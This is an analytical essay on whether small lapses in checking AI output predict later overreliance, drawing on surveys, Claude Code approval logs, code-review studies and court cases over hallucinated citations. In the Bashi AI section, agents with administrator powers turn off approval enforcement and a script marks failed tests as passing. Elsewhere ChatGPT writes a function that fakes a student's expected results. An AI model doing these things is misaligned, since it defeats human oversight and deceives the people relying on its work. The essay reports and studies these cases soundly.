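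This is a progression in what people delegate, and they may have checked the harder work as carefully as the easy work. The engineer who compared Claude Code to Google Maps described following directions without question, but others said they stayed within their own expertise so they could verify the output. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognized as a problem. The question about how much work staff could "fully delegate" was also ambiguous, because some may have taken it to mean no checking and others light checking.

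Staff also answered under their own names to Anthropic, which employs them and makes Claude. About half of the survey responses came from a general announcement, and Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably overrepresented.

One later survey of software workers did ask them to distinguish between critical and noncritical work. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, August 2026) reports responses from 119 practitioners in 17 countries. The survey asked whether they would be comfortable using AI-written code in live systems without human review. Most said no, some said yes, and a smaller group said yes only for noncritical tasks.

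That last group fits the order claim, but it was small. Most participants said they would want a review whatever the stakes. People who are uncomfortable with unreviewed code may still review it poorly. In the Claude Code test from the previous section, 86% of professional testers approved a dangerous command in plain view.

Other answers in the same survey depended heavily on how the question was worded. On most of the ten items about addiction-like behavior, more than half of participants chose "often" or "very often". Yet when de Souza Santos and colleagues asked them to describe a day without AI tools, 35 of the 119 said it would make little or no difference, and only a few mentioned feelings such as annoyance. Some participants may simply have tended to choose the higher options. A manager who only asked staff to rate how often they skip checks could be misled in the same way.

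### A student who cut back

People can also correct their own lapses. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2025 interviews with 36 graduate students at an American university, 35 of whom used AI. One doctoral student had relied heavily on ChatGPT to write code for statistical analysis and had forgotten basic steps, such as how to set up a data table.

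Two failures changed this. The student spent two hours trying to get ChatGPT to rearrange a dataset, then learned to do it in 30 minutes from documentation and videos. Soon after, a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it. ChatGPT had written a function that generated the results the student hoped to see, and the student had accepted it without noticing.

The student then went back to searching documentation and programming forums, and used AI only as a last resort. New lab rules against using AI for data entry and generating text helped. At the time of the interview, the student was still trying to rely on AI less, and worried about having "an unhealthy relationship" with handing over their thinking.

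This case counts against treating an early shortcut as a predictor of later trouble, because the shortcut led to a failure that made the student more careful. A manager who had flagged the student at the start would have been watching someone whose risk was about to fall. But the correction depended on luck, because the graph visibly failed to update. If the invented results had changed slightly with each new dataset, the student might have published them. A wrong date in an unopened summary gives no such signal.

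This case doesn't neatly fit the claim that low-stakes shortcuts come first either, because statistical analysis for research was already important work. Another student normally avoided using AI to brainstorm but did so once when stressed and out of time. Nothing in the student's account suggests that smaller lapses led up to it.

In the interviews, 33 of the 36 students justified using AI by dividing their work into tasks they could safely hand over, usually tedious ones where errors mattered little, and tasks they kept. Thirty-one described checking answers outside the AI, and 22 had stopped using it for particular tasks because it took more effort than it saved. One stopped using it to find research papers after it repeatedly invented them. These students seem to have adjusted their use based on experience, as the sensible-saving reading would predict. But Viana and colleagues point out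 that the students also needed ways to justify the remaining risks. One thought people were becoming unable to do without AI, but compared their own reliance to using a grammar checker.

### Lawyers

Three recent surveys of lawyers touch on verification without measuring how often it happens.

LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reports on 543 legal professionals in the United Kingdom in mid-2026. The share worried about inaccurate AI output had risen from 57% in early 2024 to 83%, and 94% now used AI. Just over half worried about becoming too reliant on it, and 10% said they already depended on it to do their jobs. As in the 47-country survey, wider use did not bring more confidence. LexisNexis sells AI tools that draw on its own legal databases, so it benefits when lawyers distrust general-purpose ones.

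Worry may lead lawyers to check more, but lawyers may also worry because they know they check too little. One legal manager told LexisNexis that reviewing AI output sometimes takes as long as drafting the document. Under the checking rule, lawyers are likely to skip checks in those cases, even though the stakes are high.

In a survey of more than 250 legal professionals by the recruitment firm Paragon Legal, 67% had needed to override or correct AI output, according to Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds*. Most of them must have checked at least once, since they found something to correct. The other third may have had accurate output or never looked closely enough to find a mistake. In the same survey, 58% said they would be uncomfortable submitting an AI-drafted document to a court or regulator, which suggests caution where the stakes are obvious.

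In a 2026 Bloomberg Law survey, 76% of practicing attorneys expected law graduates to be able to check citations in AI-generated material, according to ABA Journal's *New lawyers are expected to be AI savvy, new study shows*. Like the consulting employee and the project manager, a senior lawyer and a new graduate may each rely on the other to check the citations.

### What people do not notice or do not admit

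A single survey can't distinguish workers whose shortcuts will spread to higher-stakes work from workers who are sensibly saving time on low-stakes tasks. If surveyed in June, the consulting employee and a colleague who will still be reading her analyses in five years would both truthfully say that they read the AI's analyses but not its summaries.

Asking workers about the past helps only if they remember it accurately. Anthropic's staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, but they gave both figures at the same time, so the 28% came from memory. After September, the consulting employee might remember the spring as the start of a decline because she now knows how it ended.

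People also can't report a lapse they did not notice. One worker in Lee and colleagues' survey had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and "just never thought about" whether to examine the result. Lee and colleagues also found that participants sometimes confused putting less effort into the task with less effort into critical thinking, often when they were happy with the AI's output. Questions about mistakes have a similar weakness. In the 47-country survey, 56% of employees said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. The other 44% may include both careful workers and workers who check too little to notice their mistakes.

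People also hide some lapses. In the same survey, 57% of employees admitted to concealing their use of AI, such as by presenting its output as their own. The University of Melbourne and KPMG warn that respondents may have understated careless and inappropriate use, even though the survey was anonymous. Several of the graduate students also kept quiet about AI in their labs but discussed it freely with friends.

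Hidden lapses can make the totals too low, and they can also make small and large lapses appear linked when they are not. Suppose 50 of a firm's 100 employees answer honestly and the other 50 deny every lapse. In both groups, half skip checks on small tasks and a fifth skip them on large ones, and those who skip one kind are no more or less likely to skip the other.

| What employees tell the survey | Number | Number who also admit skipping large checks | Share |
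|---|---|---|---|
| They skip small checks | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| They do not skip small checks | 75 | 5 | 7% |

All employees have the same 20% risk of skipping large checks, and the survey has only separated the honest ones from the dishonest ones. The manager would wrongly conclude that people who skip small checks are three times as likely to skip large ones.

Anonymity makes people more willing to be honest, but it prevents researchers from connecting each person's answers with what that person does later, which they must do to test whether low-stakes shortcuts predict overreliance. An outside researcher could give each employee a code and keep the list of names from the employer. Employees would still have to trust that the list would stay secret, and those with the most to hide would have little reason to risk answering honestly.

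## Records of software work: approvals, permissions and code review

Programmers' tools record each approval as it happens, so the records do not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. However, they seldom show whether people read what they approved.

### What an approval leaves in the log

Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI tool that carries out programming tasks. When it shows a permission prompt in manual mode, the developer can allow the action once, allow it and stop further prompts of that kind, or refuse.

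For larger jobs, the developer can ask the agent to study the code and write a plan before it edits anything. According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer can send the plan back with changes, approve it and check each edit, or approve it and let the agent continue in auto mode, where a second AI model reviews the agent's actions.

When the code is ready, the agent or the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the project's main code. On GitHub, a website where many teams keep their code, colleagues can then comment, request changes or approve.

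| Step | What the records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request | The answer, its time, and whether the developer allowed the action once or permanently | Whether the developer read the command |
| Later action that a saved rule allows | That Claude Code approved it automatically | Which rule or setting allowed it |
| Approved plan | The time at which the agent left planning mode | Whether the developer read the plan |
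| Approved pull request | The account, the version of the code, the time and any comments | Whether a person read the code, or even made the decision |

A company has to turn on Claude Code's logging to collect the data in the first three rows. An optional trace, which Anthropic still labels as beta, also records how long each permission request waited for an answer. A developer who approved a long command in half a second cannot have read it, but one who took a minute may have been reading it or doing something else.

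Speed is harder to interpret in code review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) suggests that a fast merge could mean either a superficial review or a confident reviewer.

An approval may come from a person's account even though that person didn't make the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change to the main code. From October 3 to 16, it merged 263 pull requests, excluding automatic updates, all with the required approval. For 71 of them, the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. Manji had made the decision in some of these cases and left it to the agent in others, but nobody recorded which.

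Manji could discover this only because Claude Code had saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. It deletes them after about 30 days. The lapse in the consulting case came six months before the failure, so a transcript of it kept for only 30 days would have been deleted long before the failure.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, tested whether people become more lenient as they review more AI-written code. (This is a different Yu from the one who studied chatbot use on easy tasks.) They studied 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public GitHub projects from January to July 2025. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second half. Most of the other reviews were comments rather than rejections.

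Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. The prediction claim requires reviewers to differ in this way, but some of the differences are probably noise. The typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so one extra approval in the late half could raise their approval rate for that half by more than ten percentage points.

Reviewers who are losing interest might write vaguer comments before they start to approve more, which would give a company an early warning. Yu, Liu and Zhang measured 10,104 comments in four ways: how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often the comments referred to specific pieces of code, and whether they asked a question or suggested a change. All four measures stayed roughly flat as reviewers gained experience.

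The researchers then used a Granger test to check whether changes in comments came before changes in approval. The test compares a forecast of approvals based only on past approvals with one that also uses the vagueness of past comments. If comments became vaguer first, the second forecast should be more accurate.

The researchers divided each reviewer's history into 50 stretches, combined the reviewers, and looked at changes from one stretch to the next. Changes in approval helped forecast how often later comments referred to specific code, whether the researchers used the previous one, two, three or four stretches. Changes in the comments helped forecast approval only when they used exactly two. The researchers ran 48 such tests, and two or three would look significant by chance even if there were no real relationship in any of them.

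Comment wording therefore failed as an early warning, because it changed only after approvals had. The result is about forecasting and does not show that approving more code makes people write differently. Because the stretches are fractions of each person's history, they cannot be used to work out how many days or weeks separated the two changes.

Yu, Liu and Zhang recommend a different signal, a numerical summary of each comment's meaning, which drifted over time for individual reviewers. But this summary did not help forecast approvals either. A program that used it to identify a reviewer's later comments scored 0.74 on a standard measure of accuracy, while a program that labelled every comment "later" would score 0.71.

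*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that people's comments in the same reviews fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Those whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. The typical time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The researchers think reviewers probably had a growing backlog and inspected each change less closely. However, better code would also reduce the number of comments, because reviewers would find fewer problems.

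### Other reasons for approving more

The coding agents may have improved, since their makers updated them during 2025. To test this, Yu, Jia and colleagues estimated how much each reviewer's approvals varied with the number of agent reviews they had done and with the date. Approvals varied with the number of reviews but hardly at all with the date. This is only weak evidence against a general improvement in the agents, because a person's review count rises as the months pass, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the two effects reliably.

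The same reviewers approved human-written pull requests in the same projects at a flat or falling rate, so something specific to AI-written code must have changed. It could have been the code itself or how carefully the reviewers checked it.

Another possible explanation is that the tasks became easier. The typical pull request did not get smaller, which suggests they did not, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty. One changed line in a payment system can be harder to judge than a hundred lines of documentation.

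Reviewers may also have learned what to trust. Someone who has reviewed 30 changes by the same agent may know that it writes good tests but poor database code, and check the database code more closely. Reviewers may also have learned how to get better work out of the agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 28% of people's comments on AI-written pull requests gave the agent instructions. These skills would build up with experience, just as carelessness would. Yu, Liu and Zhang had no data on defects, which they say would provide the cleanest test.

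The rise cannot be due to people dropping out, because the comparison uses the same 400 people in both halves. But requiring ten reviews excludes anyone who tried a few AI-written changes, disliked them and gave up, so the finding is about people who were willing to continue.

A company that tracks only how often its reviewers approve changes would also miss the changes that never reach a reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had a review involving a person. Some of the people who merged code without a recorded review may have read it first.

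### Permission requests and plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. However, users rejected 39% of plans.

This could mean developers save their attention for what matters. A plan can determine hours of work, and an agent presents far fewer plans than permission requests. Someone who corrects the plan may reasonably feel less need to inspect each step.

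But the two rates do not measure how carefully developers review. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A developer who reads everything and refuses those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as one who refuses 30 at random, but the second developer stops only about one dangerous command. Plans also give people more to disagree about. A developer may send back a harmless plan because it uses an unfamiliar library or puts the steps in an awkward order.

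Few of the 1,053 testers caught a dangerous command, so many of the people behind the 97% are probably not reading closely. Some may be misjudging the stakes, since a good plan does not make every command safe. Anthropic's earlier article mentions that agents at the company deleted shared branches of code after misunderstanding an instruction, and that another tried to alter the structure of a live database. It does not describe how carefully the employees involved had read earlier requests, so these incidents cannot show whether small lapses came first.

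Anthropic also gives the two rates for all users combined, so they don't show whether the developers who approve commands fastest also send back fewer plans. The prediction claim depends on that link. If those developers send back as many plans as everyone else, quick approvals are a poor warning sign of overreliance.

### Standing permissions

Many developers let Claude Code act without asking permission. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule letting it run, without asking, some shell commands, which are text commands that can control almost anything on a computer. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice to allowing every command. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every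 five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses almost all permission requests.

A narrow rule for approving commands automatically can be sensible, because a developer who has approved the same test command 200 times learns nothing from approving it again. A broad rule is riskier because it covers commands the developer has not seen. For example, a developer who gets tired of approving a harmless Python script and allows all Python programs has also allowed one that deletes a customer database.

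When a developer approves a broad rule to run a harmless script, that rule can also let a dangerous script run without another approval request. The developer might have read that second request carefully. A low-stakes shortcut can therefore lead directly to a high-stakes failure, even if the developer has formed no habit and their trust in the AI hasn't changed. A broad rule may be a more useful warning than a quick approval because it shows which future checks will not happen.

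Claude Code's auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules so that a second AI model can review the commands. The rules apply again when the developer leaves auto mode.

### Experienced users approve and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with about 5% among people with around ten sessions.

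Anthropic thinks that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, fewer approvals would be a bad measure of carelessness, because experienced users would still be supervising the agent, though not before each action.

Some of the extra interruptions would happen anyway, because a developer who has turned off approval requests can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it and has to interrupt instead. Not all interruptions are corrections, either. In 32% of the 500,000 interruptions Anthropic analyzed, people were supplying missing technical information or correcting the agent. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which call for more input.

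Dropouts are a bigger problem here than in the study of reviewers, because Anthropic compared users at different levels of experience. For example, out of 100 new users, 20 might always let the agent work freely and 80 might never do so. If 50 of the cautious users stop using the tool, 20 of the remaining 50 users let it work freely, so the rate doubles from 20% to 40% without anyone becoming less cautious.

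Easier tasks probably do not explain why users are giving agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It estimates, from prices for similar freelance jobs, that the value of the average session rose by 27%. Giving an agent more freedom can also be a sign of skill. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from expert users, compared with five from novices, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often, even when Anthropic compared similar kinds of work.

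Better agents are plausibly part of the explanation. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the longest stretches of independent work grew steadily. If capability were the only cause, Anthropic would expect them to jump after each new model.

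One result goes against the order claim. Among actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of those in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those in complex tasks. Complexity is different from stakes, and it is hard to approve every step of a job with hundreds of steps. But if complex tasks tend to have higher stakes, people are checking less on the work where the order claim implies they would still be checking.

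### Lighter review and later defects

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when a company does less code review. It analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Staff did so within ten months, and the number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled.

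| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's written comments | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have spread the same amount of careful work across more code. He and colleagues do not report whether reviewers saved their careful reviews for the most important changes.

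Reviewing less had no visible effect on quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of pull requests. After merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a fix than a new feature. These results are the strongest evidence here against treating lighter review as a sign of later problems.

These results are not conclusive, because the company introduced automated review as people reviewed less, and the automated review may have caught errors that people would have caught before. Developers also revert only the mistakes they notice. He and colleagues had no data on outages or defects that reached customers, and they say they cannot rule out slower damage to quality.

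Other studies compare AI-written with human-written code after it has gone in, and they disagree:

- *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the human rate.
- *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that developers reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and those by another agent, Devin, about 1.3 times as often. Three other agents were close to the human rate.
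- *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at files in which a person later fixed a bug. The change just before the fix came from an AI less often than the AI's share of all changes would predict.

None of these comparisons separates carefully reviewed AI code from code approved without careful review. *Who Finishes the Job?* comes closer to testing the prediction claim because it compared agents' pull requests that later needed a fix with those that did not. The signals available at merge time differed only slightly between the two groups. The paper cites another study in which a model using the code itself predicted later changes somewhat better, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An approval record may therefore be a weak guide to whether a particular change will fail, though a reviewer's record over hundreds of changes could still be informative.

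Code review research from before coding agents gives some reason to expect such a link. Yu, Jia and colleagues cite a 2015 study that linked later defects to the quality of reviews and the number of people who took part. Repeating that work for AI-written code would require tracking the code each reviewer approved and counting the defects later found in it.

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Human approval evidently did not prevent all such harm. But users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk in ordinary use. Anthropic did not compare careful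 approvers with careless ones.

Workload could cause both lighter review and more defects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 41% of surveyed developers felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time. If approvals rise in a team under this pressure, the employer could probably do more by reducing the review queue than by reminding people to be careful.

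A few people can also account for much of a decline in code review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public AI research and development projects, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. For "fleet operators", who produced very large numbers of pull requests, the review rate fell below 30%. A company-wide average could therefore make it look as if everyone is becoming careless when most people are working as before.

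### Failures at Bashi AI

Bashi AI is one of the few companies with published records of both its failures and the review practice that preceded them. Manji reports failures of control but no outage. For the first ten weeks, administrators could merge changes without approval, and most merges had none. The company then began to enforce its approval rule, but agents with administrators' powers turned enforcement off for individual merges. On October 1, a script recorded failed tests as passing. On October 14, an agent merged a chain of pull requests through unprotected branches in less than a minute.

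Loose practice came before these failures, but also before hundreds of merges for which Manji describes no harm, and it does not explain the failures very well. The agents could get around the rule because they had the power to switch it off and because it did not cover every branch. Counting unread pull requests in August would have given a manager little warning of either problem.

### When automation removes the signal

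In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code. The second AI model did much better than the testers at catching dangerous commands, so the change may well prevent more harm than it causes. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The change also removes most of the evidence about routine approvals. A developer who never sees a request cannot approve it carelessly, but a manager can no longer tell whether that developer would have read it. Anthropic logs actions under the same label, "config", whether the current mode allows them, a saved rule allows them, or they are always safe. The logs record when a developer changes modes, but a developer who starts in auto mode and stays there leaves no such record.

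Automating some approvals can make the approval rate misleading. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 requests a month and approves 970. Of the approved requests, 900 are for the same harmless test command, so the developer saves a rule that allows it. The next month there are only 100 requests. If the developer behaves as before and approves 70 of them, the approval rate falls from 97% to 70%, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the developer had become much more careful.

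Code review is changing in a similar way. Late in the period He and colleagues studied, the company began to let AI approve some pull requests automatically. Manji notes that approvals from GitHub's own AI reviewer can now count toward the number a project requires. Unless a company separates AI approvals from its employees' approvals, a rising approval rate may reflect the AI reviewer's behavior instead of the staff's.

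## Court filings and AI incident databases

Court records of AI errors begin with a known failure, whereas software logs hold thousands of approvals but few confirmed failures. When a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case, the judge can order the lawyer to explain who used AI, who should have checked the result, and why nobody did. Few workplaces produce such detailed public accounts of careless AI use.

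Fabricated citations in court filings are informative because confirming that a case exists is routine and takes a few minutes with a legal database, yet the brief may affect whether a client goes to prison or loses custody of a child. Opponents also have good reason to look for mistakes, so errors come to light more often than they would in a meeting summary.

Checking that a cited case exists is usually worthwhile, even for a lawyer who cares only about money. At $300 an hour, a five-minute lookup costs $25. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found a median payment of $3,000 in American cases where lawyers had to pay a penalty or an opponent's costs. If opponents caught every invented case, a lookup would pay for itself when more than one citation in 120 was invented. If they caught only one in ten, the threshold would be one in 12. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026)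 cites 2025 research in which AI legal research tools hallucinated, or presented false material as fact, 17% to 33% of the time. Those rates include errors other than invented cases, and the tools have since improved, but skipping the lookup was probably still a poor way to save money.

### How a decision enters Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, maintains the best-known collection of these cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he started it in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels them.

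Charlotin includes a decision only if it discusses the use of AI more than in passing and the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, although he includes some decisions in which the court never confirmed that anyone had used AI, which he calls a judgment call.

An entry does not mean the court punished anyone. On October 12, 2026, Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, and only 116 recorded a professional sanction. Many of the rest are warnings or orders to explain. The database doesn't identify the AI tool in 466 of the 587.

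The total had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by November 23, 2026. Of the 1,492 American cases in Vaquill's count, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. These proportions have hardly changed since October 2025. The lawyers' cases are more relevant to employers, because people representing themselves have no colleagues to check their work and usually no training in how to do it.

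New cases seem to be declining. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI. If he is right, the decline is not evidence that lawyers are checking more, because better tools would produce fewer fabricated citations even if lawyers checked less.

Part of the decline may also reflect delays in adding cases to the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in the database in late December 2025. By early April it held 1,522, an increase of 810, though only 462 cases came from the first quarter. Charlotin evidently added hundreds of older decisions, and he will probably find more from recent months too.

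### Solo lawyers and small firms

Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (October 2025) examined 114 American cases from the database in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. She identified the lawyers from the court orders and looked up the size of their firms. In a few cases she had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, for instance because the lawyer had no website.

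The cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Sixty-five were lawyers working alone and 51 were firms of two to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. Pfefferkorn connects the high share of small practices to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff, which lead lawyers to use AI and leave them little time to check its output.

That explanation is plausible, but most American law firms are small, so a random sample of firms would also be mostly small ones. Large firms may skip just as many checks but catch more of the errors before filing, since more people handle each brief. Researchers can't use the database to tell a firm that checks everything from one that skips early checks but catches its errors before filing.

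### Why the count is not a rate

Nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI, so the share of those that contain hallucinations can't be calculated. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* compares the 955 American cases then in Charlotin's database with about 40 million cases filed since January 2023, and gets a rate of one in 41,000. But the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI. If AI helped with filings in 10% of them, the rate would be about one in 4,200, and if it helped in 1%, about one in 420.

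The true share of filings that involve AI is probably rising fast. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) describes Stanford University research that found signs of AI use in over a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection. These signs don't prove that AI was used, and the two counties may not be typical.

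The number of fabricated citations is also uncertain. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 and 797 cases, respectively. Collections also differ in what they include. The British barrister Matthew Lee (2026) counts suspected cases along with confirmed ones in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. All of them omit false citations that neither the judge nor the opposing side noticed.

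Researchers could estimate the missing number by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings. Software that verifies citations automatically might make this affordable. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) discusses such software as a way to relieve courts. But the study would measure how often citations are false, not how often lawyers skip checking them. A lawyer who never checks citations but uses an accurate tool would appear as careful as one who reads every case.

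### Lawyers with more than one case

Five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases. Four appeared twice, and the fifth, a family-court lawyer, appeared in four cases within 30 days. Together they account for 12 cases, so the sample contains roughly 107 lawyers or legal teams, of whom about one in 20 had another case. The United States has more than 1.3 million lawyers, so the chance that any given lawyer would appear in the sample even once was below one in 10,000. A lawyer with one such case is therefore far more likely than average to have another.

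However, this only weakly supports the prediction claim, because both lapses are serious and the first is a lagging indicator. An employer would see it only after its lawyer had angered a judge.

Repeat cases also have ordinary explanations. Once a court catches a lawyer, other judges and opponents may look harder at that lawyer's filings. A lawyer who files many briefs using AI also has more chances to submit an AI error than one who files few or never uses AI. The family-court lawyer may have written all four filings before the first court objected, in which case the four cases might reflect a single lapse.

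### A first use of ChatGPT

A case would support the claim that low-stakes shortcuts predict overreliance if it showed that the lawyer had earlier stopped checking AI output on less important work. *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem of AI-invented citations famous, counts against the claim. One of the two sanctioned lawyers told the court that he had never used ChatGPT for legal research before and had not realized it could invent cases.

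He therefore had no run of accurate answers to make him complacent, and no habit of skipping this check on AI-generated research. He badly misjudged how often the tool made mistakes. His firm could not have caught the problem by monitoring his earlier AI use, because there was none. He may have been careless about other things before, but his explanation to the court contains no evidence of it.

### Butler Snow's false citations

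In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a lawsuit by an Alabama prisoner, the law firm Butler Snow represented the former head of the state's prisons. In May 2025, the firm filed two motions containing five false citations from ChatGPT. The *Sanctions Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama describes in unusual detail how this happened.

In June 2023, Butler Snow warned its lawyers that AI output could look well researched and be entirely wrong. It required them to get written permission from their practice group head before using such tools for research, and to check all results by traditional methods. The partner who added the citations admitted that he knew about the restrictions and ignored them.

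His account of his ChatGPT use resembles carry-over. He began using AI products in about March 2024, and at first asked ChatGPT about diet, family trips and colleges for his son. He then used it for what he called "basic" tasks at work, such as background on a witness and a survey of prison policies. Eventually he asked it for cases to support two legal arguments, and pasted them in without looking them up.

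The stakes rose with each use he described, but he didn't say whether he checked ChatGPT's answers. He may have verified the witness's background carefully, or he may have had good experiences with the easier questions and expected the same accuracy from the harder ones, as participants did in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues.

A colleague's account contains a clearer earlier lapse. This lawyer drafted both motions, received the partner's changes, and then signed and filed the motions. He told the judge that he did not normally check citations his supervisors added. The head of the group explained that this had seemed safe because, for almost 15 years, the two supervising partners had mostly taken their citations from earlier briefs, where they already knew the cases. Checking those citations again would have found very few errors.

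The colleague thought he was handling citations from the usual source, so he did not know that the use of ChatGPT had changed the chance of an error. The head of the group skimmed one of the motions on a Sunday night and replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes, partly because the partner had already reviewed it. He did not review the other motion at all.

Skipping the check was therefore a long-standing routine before the failure. But it was always a lapse in important work, because the colleague was signing court filings. The case resembles the Bedford crash more than the consulting example, because the same omission had been harmless until the failure.

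The firm also paid for a review in which 28 lawyers from an outside firm checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings by the lawyers involved, going back to April 2023. They found no other fabricated citations. Accident investigators rarely have such a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong. The result supports the partner's statement that he had used ChatGPT for citations only in these two motions. It doesn't show that anyone had looked up the other citations before filing them, because a citation copied unread from a reliable brief looks the same as one that somebody checked.

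The partner may also have misjudged the stakes. One motion sought permission to question the prisoner under oath, and the two sides disagreed only about when. Butler Snow (2025) told the court that motions of this sort did not need extensive citations and that the legal points in them were correct. The partner was adding support for an obvious point in the second motion at 2:45 on a Sunday morning, and the citations may have felt like a formality. The judge saw the citations as serious misconduct, and she publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

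The judge did not sanction the firm because she found that it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. But the firm's policy produced a misleading record of AI use. The head of the group had never received a request to use ChatGPT for research, and he knew of nobody who relied on AI for court filings. A manager who counted those requests would have concluded that nobody was using ChatGPT.

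### A firm that trained its staff

In January 2026, a lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, filed a brief with fictitious citations and invented quotations. He presumably knew the risks well. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that he led his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Lori Will recounted a lawyer's explanation that he had used AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations before filing. He attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. In terms of the checking rule, he treated the paralegal as the person downstream who would catch any error. Will replied that a lawyer cannot delegate this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

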